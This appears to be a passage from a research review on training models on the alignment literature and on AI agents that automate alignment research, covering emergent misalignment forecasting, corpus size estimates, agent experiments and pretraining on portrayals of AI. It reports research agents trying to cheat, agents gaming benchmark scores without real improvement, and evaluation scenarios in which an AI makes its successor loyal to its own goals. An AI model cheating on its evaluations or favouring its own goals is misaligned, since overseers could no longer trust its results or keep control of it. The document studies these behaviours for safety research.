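Many empirical alignment questions have the same form as the machine learning comparisons. Researchers can ask which of two jailbreaks succeeds more often, or whether a training method will reduce deception on a benchmark, and then run the experiment to find out. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions for *Alignment Forecasting* about emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on data with a narrow flaw makes a model misbehave more broadly. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as sycophancy, and the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning the model on that dataset will clearly increase the failure on a set of multiple-choice questions. The test questions used new datasets and stronger models than the training questions did.

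The researchers measured how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Frontier models that simply answered the question scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Fine-tuning an open model on outcomes raised its score from 0.55 to 0.68. Training on written reasoning did not help either this model or GPT-4.1.

The best method scored 0.80. In it, a language model first inspects the dataset and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour. A simple regression then combines those ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it. Evidence about the particular case therefore helped more than anything a frontier model recalled about alignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also supports this, using a measurement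 that requires no knowledge of the literature. It found that the fine-tuned model behaved worse on test prompts that were closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour.

A forecaster can learn to predict the results of a test without learning to predict the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Removing training examples that the forecasting method flagged often reduced misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

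Researchers often have to design the measure too. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method in four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the human experts fell by about half, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks.

Researchers will only later be able to observe the outcomes of some alignment questions, such as whether a method that works on today's models also works on much more capable ones. They may never be able to safely observe others, such as whether a model that passes every test would behave well if it had a real opportunity to cause serious harm. In training, a judge's opinion can replace the missing outcome. In one task in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a model plans the best first experiment for an alignment proposal, and a critic grades the plan on research taste and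 expertise. Training on such grades teaches a model to write plans that the critic grades highly, so the model also learns any mistakes the critic makes about which experiments are informative.

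## The alignment literature as training data

Most of the experiments so far trained models on text from other fields. Much of the alignment literature is also available for training as a single downloadable dataset. The dataset covers some parts of the field much better than others, and it is very small by pretraining standards.

### The Alignment Research Dataset

In *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered the field's papers and posts into the Alignment Research Dataset. The two largest sources they analysed were arXiv and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss their work. They also collected blogs, books, newsletters and transcripts of talks. They put the total at 89.2 million tokens, which may include texts they collected only for comparison.

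The team began with a bibliography from early 2020 and added papers by hand, leaving out doubtful cases. In this first version, the number of alignment preprints seemed to fall after 2020. The researchers suspected that their lists were out of date, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the papers that alignment papers cite. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added everything that scored above 75%. With these additions, the dataset showed rapid growth instead of a decline. A developer who trains on an old copy of the dataset would have similar gaps in their training data.

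To find out which subjects the field covers, the researchers used a language model to turn each article's title and abstract into 768 numbers. They then sorted the articles into five clusters of similar texts and named each cluster after skimming its contents:

- alignment foundations, which tries to find precise concepts for reasoning about advanced AI
- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment and usually learn by reinforcement
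- tool alignment, about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models
- value alignment, about working out what people want and keeping AI systems from acting against it
- AI governance, about how society should handle advanced AI

The foundations cluster had 988 articles and the governance cluster had 383. Most of the foundations work appeared on the Alignment Forum and had few links to the applied clusters, and a small number of people wrote a disproportionate share of it. Six researchers had each written more than 60 articles across the forum and arXiv. A model trained on this text would therefore learn much of the field's conceptual work from a few prolific authors. It might learn their views as the field's views, particularly if the training text left out comments that disagreed with them.

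The 2022 version contains little about newer subjects. None of the five clusters is about evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Two years later, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated that more than 100 people worked on them full time. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that some important topics may be missing because researchers consider them too dangerous to publish, and that counting articles favours questions that are easy to write about.

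People first used the dataset mainly for search. According to *AI Alignment Literature* (2022), a group of software engineers set out to make it searchable for researchers. Kirchner and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, to write summaries. Summaries are useful to researchers, but writing them requires little of the judgement needed to plan an article.

### The size of the literature

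A hobby project from 2026, *Reading Safety*, gives a more recent count. Its developer ran the collection code again to pick up newer posts and added the blogs of three organisations that do safety research: Anthropic, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. After discarding every document longer than 8,000 tokens, the developer had about 13,500 documents for training and another 1,000 for validation. The training documents therefore hold at most

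$$13{,}500 \times 8{,}000 = 108 \text{ million tokens}$$

The project used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The model's published description, Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024), gives a pretraining corpus of more than 15 trillion tokens. One copy of the literature would make up at most

$$\frac{1.08\times10^{8}}{1.5\times10^{13}} \approx 0.0007\%$$

of that, or one token in about 139,000. A developer could raise this share by repeating the documents or by having a model rewrite them. The next table uses twenty copies, around the most that helped in the experiments by Sedova and colleagues, and the roughly 350-fold expansion of EntiGraph:

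| Alignment text | Tokens | Share of 15 trillion tokens of pretraining | Share of 100 billion tokens of midtraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 108 million | 0.0007% | 0.11% |
| Twenty copies | 2.2 billion | 0.014% | 2.2% |
| 350-fold synthetic expansion | 38 billion | 0.25% | 38% |

Even the full expansion would be a minor part of pretraining, but it would take up more than a third of a midtraining mix. A developer who wanted to use all of it would have to put most of it in pretraining. Writing that much is feasible, since models wrote about 11 billion tokens of documents about AI systems for *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such text affects model behaviour.

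The estimate of 108 million tokens is too high for the documents it counts, because most of them must be shorter than the limit. If they average 4,000 tokens, the total is 54 million. But even the 108 million estimate is too low for the literature as a whole, because the filter excludes longer documents, such as a research paper of 10,000 tokens. The filtered set therefore probably favours forum posts over full papers. The developer also removed four sources, including Distill, an online journal known for its interpretability articles. The estimate also omits unpublished work inside AI companies.

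The field's boundaries are a larger source of uncertainty. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the field as a collection of research directions that share a goal but not a methodology, and includes robustness and interpretability among its objectives. Counting all research on those two subjects would make the alignment literature much larger. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* even lists the coding benchmark SWE-bench among the year's work on evaluations.

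Real corpora also contain many copies and retellings. The same result may appear as a preprint, a forum post, a newsletter summary and a news story, and developers often give papers extra weight. Repetition and weighting could easily make the effective share several times larger. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, one copy would make up only 0.007% of pretraining.

General discussion of AI is far more common than alignment research. Tice and colleagues used word lists to filter text about AI out of a web corpus, and the lists flagged 9.3% of the corpus, about 13,000 times the estimated share of the alignment literature. The lists were broad and probably caught many pages that mention AI only in passing. Still, a model must learn about AI mostly from people who do not do alignment research.

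How well a model knows a particular result depends more on how often that result appears in the training data, and in how many forms, than on any of these shares. Hundreds of texts may repeat a famous finding but leave out a useful detail from the same paper.

### An attempt to train on it

*Reading Safety* is the only public attempt that seems to have continued a large model's training on this literature as a whole. The developer removed links and formatting errors, kept only the text of each document, and trained the model to predict it token by token.

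Changing all 70 billion parameters would have required many chips, so the developer used QLoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small adapter. If $W$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Suppose $W$ has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. With $r = 16$, the two small matrices have about 262,000 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. QLoRA also stores the original weights at low precision to save memory.

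Training took 11 hours on a single Nvidia GH200 chip. Such a chip performs at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at the usual precision, and training an adapter takes roughly four operations per parameter for each token. The run can therefore have processed no more than about

$$\frac{39{,}600 \times 10^{15}}{4 \times 7\times10^{10}} \approx 140 \text{ million tokens}$$

and probably well under 100 million, since real training never reaches a chip's full speed. The model must have seen most documents only once or a few times. In the main EntiGraph experiment, by contrast, a much smaller model made two passes through 455 million synthetic tokens derived from only 1.3 million tokens of source text.

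The developer reported no strong effect on behaviour. The tuned model showed somewhat more awareness of safety and security considerations. It also tended to start its answers with definitions and assumptions, in the style of posts on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much alignment discussion. The change of style is unsurprising if the length limit left mostly forum posts.

This is weak evidence that models gain little from training on the literature. A small adapter can store only limited new knowledge, and the experiments with invented biographies showed that one pass over plain text is a poor way to teach a model facts. Llama 3.3 had probably already been trained on many of the documents, because its pretraining data runs to December 2023 and the original dataset dates from 2022. The project therefore tested the effect of a little more exposure to the literature, not the difference between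 training with and without it.

The project is equally weak evidence that such training helps. The developer promised transcripts and evaluations on the project's page, but the page had none, so the only evidence for the reported awareness is the developer's impression. A model can also mention safety more often without getting better at research.

The developer cites a study by Tice and colleagues as more rigorous. Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about AI. They measured which actions the models chose in hypothetical situations, but nobody appears to have published a comparably careful test of research skill.

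A modest version would cost little more than the hobby project. Researchers could train one adapter on alignment papers, a second on the same number of tokens from other machine learning papers, and a third on rewritten alignment papers. They could then compare all three with the original model on the rated arguments and on predicting the results of alignment experiments done after the model's training cutoff. The second adapter matters most because, without it, any improvement could be due to more training on machine learning papers in general.

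### Recording researchers at work

Training on more copies of the alignment literature would not supply the thinking that the papers leave out. When a model reconstructs that thinking from a finished paper, it works from a text that already includes the outcome. In 2023, a software engineer proposed that alignment researchers record their actual research process so that future models could be trained on it.

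The edit history of a shared document was one of the most promising sources of training data. A model could see a half-finished draft and learn to predict what the author would delete or add next. Reviewers' comments would give it practice in responding to criticism. One engineer thought that recordings of code mattered less, since coding models would improve anyway.

Recordings of screens and keystrokes would also capture the searching, reading and debugging that documents omit. Recorded meetings would add the questions researchers ask one another. The most detailed record would come from researchers who explain their reasoning aloud as they work. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda had already filmed himself testing whether a small language model could infer the positions of its tokens without the usual position signals. He estimated that narrating an hour of ordinary work would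 make it take 10% to 20% longer.

Recording researchers as they reason aloud could produce a large amount of text quickly. At 150 words a minute, an hour of speech is 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens. A researcher who narrated for one hour on each of 200 working days would produce 2.4 million tokens a year, which would take 20 to 40 extra hours. Forty-five such researchers would match the literature estimate of 108 million tokens in a single year. Speech is repetitive and full of false starts, so these tokens would hold fewer facts than a paper does, but they would include the false starts, which are part of what papers lack.

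The main drawback of a central archive is the risk to privacy. The archive would be valuable to a hacker, and an insider could easily leak it. It could contain private conversations, personal details and unpublished methods that make AI systems more capable. A model trained on the archive might reveal any of this to a user who found the right prompt. Restricting the model to a small, trusted group would reduce the danger, but fewer researchers would benefit.

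Other people in a meeting would have to agree to the recording and know its purpose. The engineer also worried that researchers might feel pressure to take part, and that a field known for constant surveillance would put newcomers off. The suggested safeguards were to limit access to a few people and let researchers keep their own recordings until they chose to release them.

The engineer hoped that the data would speed up alignment research without giving other fields the same advantage. That seems plausible for conceptual work, but recordings of empirical work would mostly show ordinary machine learning, and a company could use them to train agents that make models more capable.

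For experiments that a program can score, agents' logs could replace many of these recordings without the privacy problems. Recordings of people would be harder to replace in conceptual research, where an expert's notes might show why a promising argument failed. No one yet knows whether a model could learn good judgement from such notes.

### Whether scarce data limits automated research

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that a shortage of examples and expert feedback could contribute to two problems. A model might lack the ability to do alignment research at the level of top experts, or it might have the ability but its developers might fail to bring it out.

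A few thousand examples may be enough to draw out knowledge a model already has, but they are unlikely to teach it an ability it lacks. Fine-tuning on only 6,000 known outcomes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at comparing machine learning ideas by about 25 points, probably because the model already had most of the relevant knowledge. By that standard, 13,500 alignment documents are a lot, but most are finished articles, and few pose a problem and give an answer that can be checked.

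Carlsmith also lists shortages of time, computing power, staff and effort. For most of these, he recommends making the necessary investment, but he warns that scarce data "could prove more fundamental". He thinks the data shortage is especially pressing in alignment because the field is so young, whereas the other shortages would similarly affect other uses of AI for safety.

Reinforcement learning may reduce the need for examples because the model produces its own training data by attempting problems. It requires the problems and a way to score the attempts. In explaining why evaluation matters, Carlsmith notes that developers who can evaluate a kind of work can train directly on the evaluation signal. The engineer who proposed the recordings expected a reinforcement learner to need much less data from the field at the start, but still preferred to get as far as possible by imitation, arguing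 that a model trained to maximise a reward is more likely to learn to cheat.

This reply is strongest for empirical research. A benchmark can score thousands of attempts to make a small model less deceptive, even if only a few papers describe good methods. Developers still have to build the benchmark, and a model may find ways to raise the score without reducing deception. But a good benchmark can provide far more feedback than the experts who designed it could give by hand.

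The same shortage of experts limits reinforcement learning for conceptual research. If one in 1,000 of a model's arguments is worth having, and an expert needs half an hour to judge each, finding a good one would take about 500 hours of expert time. Better pretraining data could make good arguments more common. If it raised the rate to one in 100, finding one would take about 50 hours.

An AI judge would be cheaper, but it has to learn what a good argument looks like. Carlsmith notes that human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so even their ratings are an uncertain standard. He proposes automating empirical research first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. If that works, developers would need fewer examples of good conceptual work, though they would still need some to check the new methods.

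The shortage of alignment literature does not seem to be an absolute barrier. Scores on the rated conceptual arguments have risen even though the literature is still tiny, and agents like those built by Chen and colleagues can read papers while they work.

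## What automated alignment researchers take from the literature

AI agents already carry out some alignment research from start to finish, and they read papers as they work. Their results can show how much a research agent gains from access to the field's literature. The most detailed evidence comes from an August 2026 study in which Chen and colleagues had agents devise training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, in a small model.

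### From a survey to a trained model

The ten failures include sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking, hallucination and privacy violations. The agents worked on one failure at a time, each in an open model with two to seven billion parameters. Before each run, four agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature. One covered general methods of safety training, another covered methods for the particular failure, a third covered the failure's causes and measurement, and the fourth covered recent work in neighbouring areas. For each method, they wrote an entry with the training objective, the steps, the settings and a note on when the method is likely to help.

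Five researcher agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeated the same cycle:

1. It reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper that cites at least five works and contains no results.
3. A monitoring model checks that the code follows the rules and matches the paper.
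4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the score and code to a forum that all five agents can read.

The agents could also add to the survey. One agent working on sycophancy added an entry on how to stop a model from forgetting other skills, based on work from 2025 and 2026. Opus 4.8 may have seen little of that work in training.

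The rules barred agents from writing the training answers themselves or taking them from any stronger model. Agents therefore could not just pass on their own good behaviour, so the study mainly tests how well they choose and combine training methods.

Because the score is a geometric mean across benchmarks, one weak result pulls it down. The best sycophancy method closed 67.7% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, but scored only 26.4% overall. That implies about 8% on the third benchmark, since

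$$\sqrt[3]{0.677 \times 0.333 \times 0.08} \approx 0.26$$

### Results against human researchers

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to a summary by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work. For all ten failures, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check on general ability missed these drops because it could only detect ones larger than about 11 to 13 points.

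For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and covered seven of the ten failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the target model with it three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it.

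The comparison favored the agents, who saw a score after every attempt and could revise their methods, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a random error of three points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

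In the deception results, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on which human ideas they are compared with. Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human idea. The lead is much larger against the average human idea, since the agents' best methods, chosen from many attempts, closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the ideas of six human researchers closed 20% on average.

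Those two ideas were also similar in that both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly. Both write-ups cite the same earlier paper on consistency training. The agent's main refinement was to pair true and false premises in otherwise identical prompts, so that the model had to respond to whether the premise was true and not to the presence of added text. The agent's write-up gives the wrong title and year for the earlier paper, but the agent still used the technique well.

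### Removing the literature

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy task with some of them removed. The scores are for the best method among the first 150:

| Literature survey | Web access | Shared forum | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 23.3% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 17.1% |
| Fixed copy | No | Yes | 29.4% |
| No | No | Yes | 20.7% |

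The agents had no web access in either condition behind the fall from 29.4% to 20.7%, so the comparison is between agents with a fixed survey and agents with no outside literature. It does not show what the survey adds for an agent that can also search the web.

The full system, with both the survey and web access, scored 6.1 points lower than the version with only a fixed survey. Web access could have distracted the agents, but chance is a more likely explanation. Each condition in the table was run once, and repeat runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps in the table. The finding that removing web access did no detectable harm is just as uncertain. It is reasonable to expect a good survey to help, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does.

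Even a reliable difference would measure only the value of literature in context. Let $S(w,c)$ be an agent's score, where $w$ is 1 if its model learned the alignment literature in pretraining and 0 if not, and $c$ is 1 if the agent can read that literature while it works and 0 if not. The experiment compares

$$S(1,1) - S(1,0) = 29.4\% - 20.7\% = 8.7 \text{ points}$$

on the assumption that Opus 4.8 had read much of the public literature. The value of knowledge in the weights would be $S(1,0)-S(0,0)$. Nobody has measured $S(0,0)$, which would require a model as capable as Opus 4.8 that had learned no alignment literature. Nor can the size of the survey's effect stand in for it. A small effect could mean that the model already knew what the survey contained, or that the literature mattered little in any form.

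The agents with no outside literature still closed 20.7% of the gap, not far below the full system. They had whatever Opus 4.8 remembered, a briefing on the task, and the scores of all earlier attempts. After 150 attempts, an agent could have reached a good method by trial and error even if it remembered few papers. The first method each agent proposed, before it had seen any scores, would better test what it knew at the start.

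The forum gave agents another kind of knowledge in context by letting them read one another's results. Without the forum, the score fell by 6.2 points. This difference is no more certain than the others, but it is consistent with the finding that records of past experiments improve a model's forecasts of new ones. Such records also contain results too recent and specific to be in any pretraining corpus.

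### Convergence on published methods

The agents' methods followed the literature closely. Of the methods they proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a 2023 paper about synthetic data. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly direct preference optimisation, its best-known form. For jailbreaks, they combined ordinary safety training with edits to a direction in the model's internal activity that research published in 2024 found to control refusal.

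Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. Scores also influenced the agents' choice of method. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference training about halfway through, once it was scoring better. An agent that can run experiments can therefore replace the first method it takes from a paper.

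To measure variety, the researchers sorted the methods into families and computed the entropy of recent proposals,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share that belongs to family $i$. With eight families, entropy can range from 0 bits, when every method belongs to one family, to 3 bits, when all eight are equally common.

They used this measure to test whether human ideas would widen the search for defences against jailbreaks. In some teams of five agents, each agent received a different human idea. Other teams shared one idea, and the rest received none. Variety began at 1.9 bits in teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits in teams with one, but this difference disappeared after about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is about the variety when 92% of methods come from one family and 8% from another. The teams without human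 ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error.

A larger comparison also found similar performance between 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not. Both groups read the same survey, which consisted largely of ideas that people had published, so the experiment tested only whether a researcher's choice of starting point adds anything to the survey, not whether human ideas are useful to agents.

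In another test, an agent could train a model only if a judge with web access rated its proposed method as sufficiently surprising. With this filter, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so the agents' winning methods without the filter were about as novel as the human ideas.

The more novel methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. Results were mixed in Petri, a tool in which one model holds conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method made the model much safer on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the usual method and barely better than no training. There was only one run for each failure, so these results are weak evidence about whether novelty helps in general. They show that Opus 4.8 could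 produce unusual methods that worked, though it seldom proposed them unprompted. The convergence therefore partly reflects the model's default choice of ideas, which a developer can change without changing the corpus.

### When the literature is thin or lopsided

Following the dominant method does little harm if that method is good. The dominant methods for the ten failures probably were, because Chen and colleagues chose widely studied failures. For a newer problem, the few existing papers might all take the same poor approach, or the literature might lack the technique that works.

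Another experiment on sycophancy gives some idea of what a missing technique could cost. The researchers barred agents from using certain kinds of training and compared the best methods from each full run:

| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
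| Any method | 26.4% |

Self-distillation here means training a model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The agents that could not use it, and were limited to supervised fine-tuning on data they built, proposed more methods than any other group but still came last. When the researchers allowed self-distillation, 84% of the methods that passed the ability check used it.

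An agent that has never read about a technique is better off than one forbidden to use it, because it could still invent the technique or borrow it from another field. Self-distillation is common throughout machine learning, so a model could learn about it without reading any alignment papers. Activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it runs, is more closely tied to interpretability and alignment. It appeared in 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run and probably accounts for much of the last 7.7 points of the gain. That part of the gain is a closer analogy to what an agent might lose without the alignment literature, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

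Evidence from other sciences suggests that agents stay close to whatever they are given to read. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas in 12 fields. Each idea started from five related papers. They turned each text into a vector and measured how far an idea $v$ was from the average $\bar{s}$ of its five starting papers:

$$d = 1 - \cos(v, \bar{s})$$

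The ideas had an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited one of the starting papers. A model that could not search for more papers had the lowest average, 0.265. The four kinds of agent that could search averaged about 0.336, roughly halfway between that model and the human papers. These agents also differed from the model in other ways, so search may not explain the whole increase.

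Search did not bring the ideas closer to what the field did next. Ideas generated without search covered 33.1% of the following year's most common topics, while those from agents that could search covered between 23.4% and 32.8%. Of all the ideas, 90.4% contained a method absent from the starting papers, but only 10.5% posed a new research question. If alignment agents behave the same way, they may find new answers to the questions in the literature but seldom notice when an important question is missing.

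The human comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else. Most of the ideas also came from open models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, and stronger models may produce ideas further from the starting papers. But GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, produced ideas closer to the starting papers than the other four models did.

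The choice of papers matters too. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) compared 45,000 machine learning ideas that models generated from different sets of papers. The models tended to rely heavily on the same few papers. Groups of ideas that drew on more varied sources were more varied, with a correlation of 0.70. This suggests that a survey devoted mostly to one approach could narrow an agent's search even if it mentions the alternatives.

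Agents can also converge on similar methods without reading much. On *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of real AI research tasks, the instructions strongly encouraged a literature search, but agents rarely did one. In more than 20 runs of a task on learning new skills without losing old ones, every method was a variation on the same combination of two known techniques. That combination must have come from the task materials or from the models' weights. If it came from the weights, a lopsided pretraining corpus could narrow the range of methods an agent considers before it reads any papers.

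The scoring loop may also narrow the agents' search. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes how research agents settle on a shrinking set of changes that reliably raise the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system. This would happen even if the agents were trained on a balanced literature.

Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the dominant method from the survey, blocking web access and recording what the agents propose first. If the agents still chose that method before seeing any scores, the preference would have to come from their weights. If they chose something else and moved towards the dominant method later, the scores would explain the change.

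### An earlier study with different starting points

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), had already found that starting points can matter a great deal. Their agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with the help of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered,

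$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained strong model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

with each term measured as accuracy on test questions.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23 on a task that involved judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. This was a fairer contest than the one in August because the people could see their scores and try again, though they worked far fewer hours than the agents. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their 0.97 partly reflects fitting to the test.

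Each agent had started from a different but deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

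This seems to conflict with the August result that different human ideas did not help. The vagueness of the suggestions may explain the difference. In early trials, Wen and colleagues gave agents a large pool of specific ideas pre-written by Claude, and the agents did much worse. A detailed idea may commit an agent to an approach that fails in practice, when a vague direction would have let it adapt. The August agents also ran on a stronger model, worked on different problems, and began with a literature survey, which may already have given them enough directions.

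The agents' methods drew on published work here too. One method, which scored 0.93, began with a known technique for finding, without labels, a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. The agent used this to decide how much to trust each of the weak model's labels, then added further training of its own design.

In the early trials, agents did best when they could freely browse a complete local copy of one another's findings. Keyword search worked less well because an agent had to know what to look for. The same may be true of published papers. An agent with a search tool can miss a relevant paper if it can't draw the right search terms from its weights or its notes. This is one way pretraining could still matter to an agent with access to the whole literature.

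Not all of the successes transferred to new settings. The best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. Another worked on mathematics but made results worse on code. A method that had earlier scored 0.78 brought no measurable improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Agents in both studies also sometimes tried to cheat, though in August the researchers flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods and left all 39 out of their reported results.

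### Research without a reliable score

In both studies, the agents could use a program to check whether a method had worked. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research is different. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Some tasks without clear criteria are still easy to check, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. It is harder to check a conclusion about what a set of experiments implies for a new model's safety, because experts may all make the same mistake.

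An agent that learns from human approval on such a task will tend to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will be the ones they are least likely to notice. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors, as they did with the nineteenth-century belief that light travels through an invisible medium. In alignment, an error might not become clear until a dangerous system has been deployed.

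This argument does not depend on agents lacking knowledge or trying to mislead anyone. It does make convergence more worrying. When a benchmark scores every attempt, a hundred similar methods waste computing time but do not mislead the researchers. When people have to combine the papers into a judgement about safety, they face the same problem as with the ten papers that all rest on one unproven theory. In a simple statistical model where the errors of any two papers have correlation $\rho$, $n$ papers carry as much information as

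$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten papers are worth about 1.8 independent papers, and 1,000 are worth only 2.0. Agents can produce far more papers than people can, but at this level of correlation the extra volume would add almost nothing.

Bowkis and colleagues list shared weights and shared training data among the causes of correlated errors among agents. Copies of one model have learned the same literature and may misread it in the same way. Training every agent on synthetic papers from a single generator could make this worse, even if it helped them remember the field's results.

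The August study also shows how much the agents depended on the quality of their benchmarks. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others that measured the same failure. Using several benchmarks only partly solves this problem. For deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored about as safe on Petri as the winner, so the later gains in score may have brought little real improvement.

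Chen and colleagues do not claim that their findings extend to research that is hard to check. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized" before "alignment failures".

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research that people completed after the model's training cutoff, so the answers are known but were not in its training data. They also propose having an agent replace a large body of papers with a few new ones that capture what the originals established. A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. People would then have less to check and fewer overlapping results to combine. But the second agent may have learned many of the original conclusions in pretraining, so the test would work only for papers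 that were not in its training data.

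## What safety writing in the corpus does to a model's behaviour

The literature that could teach a model alignment research describes many AI systems that deceive people, resist shutdown and seek power, as do science fiction and news reports. A model that learns to predict this text also learns what people expect an AI to do, and it may act on those expectations once post-training has turned it into an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. If the effect is strong, developers have a reason to remove some of this text, even though it might make a model a better researcher.

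### Training with different portrayals of AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on 500 billion tokens of unfiltered web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For another, they filtered out as much text about AI as they could. For two more, they kept the unfiltered corpus and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behave badly for one model and well for the other.

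The filter used lists of words and names to remove every document that mentioned "Skynet", "DeepMind", "Redwood Research", "RLHF" (training on human feedback) or "transformer" (the design behind most language models). It also removed any document that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous" or "deceives". The researchers tuned the lists on 529 labelled documents, some from LessWrong and the Alignment Research Dataset, and aimed to catch all 230 that showed machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people. The lists flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text and 7.9% of the midtraining text, which the researchers replaced with random repeats of the remaining documents. The filter must have removed nearly all of the alignment literature, along with a great deal of ordinary machine learning.

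To measure behaviour, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from texts about AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. For example, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. Articles, essays and podcasts supplied 2,671 questions, and the synthetic documents describe situations like those. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. No synthetic document drew on the textbook questions, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations.

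The table gives the share of misaligned choices before and after post-training:

| Text about AI in the corpus | Article questions, before | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 29.2% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 24.6% |
| Unfiltered, plus bad conduct | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 19.0% |
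| Unfiltered, plus good conduct | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Filtered, plus good conduct | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

Adding portrayals of good conduct worked far better than filtering, and it worked on the textbook questions too. Portrayals of bad conduct raised misaligned choices by only six points on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook ones.

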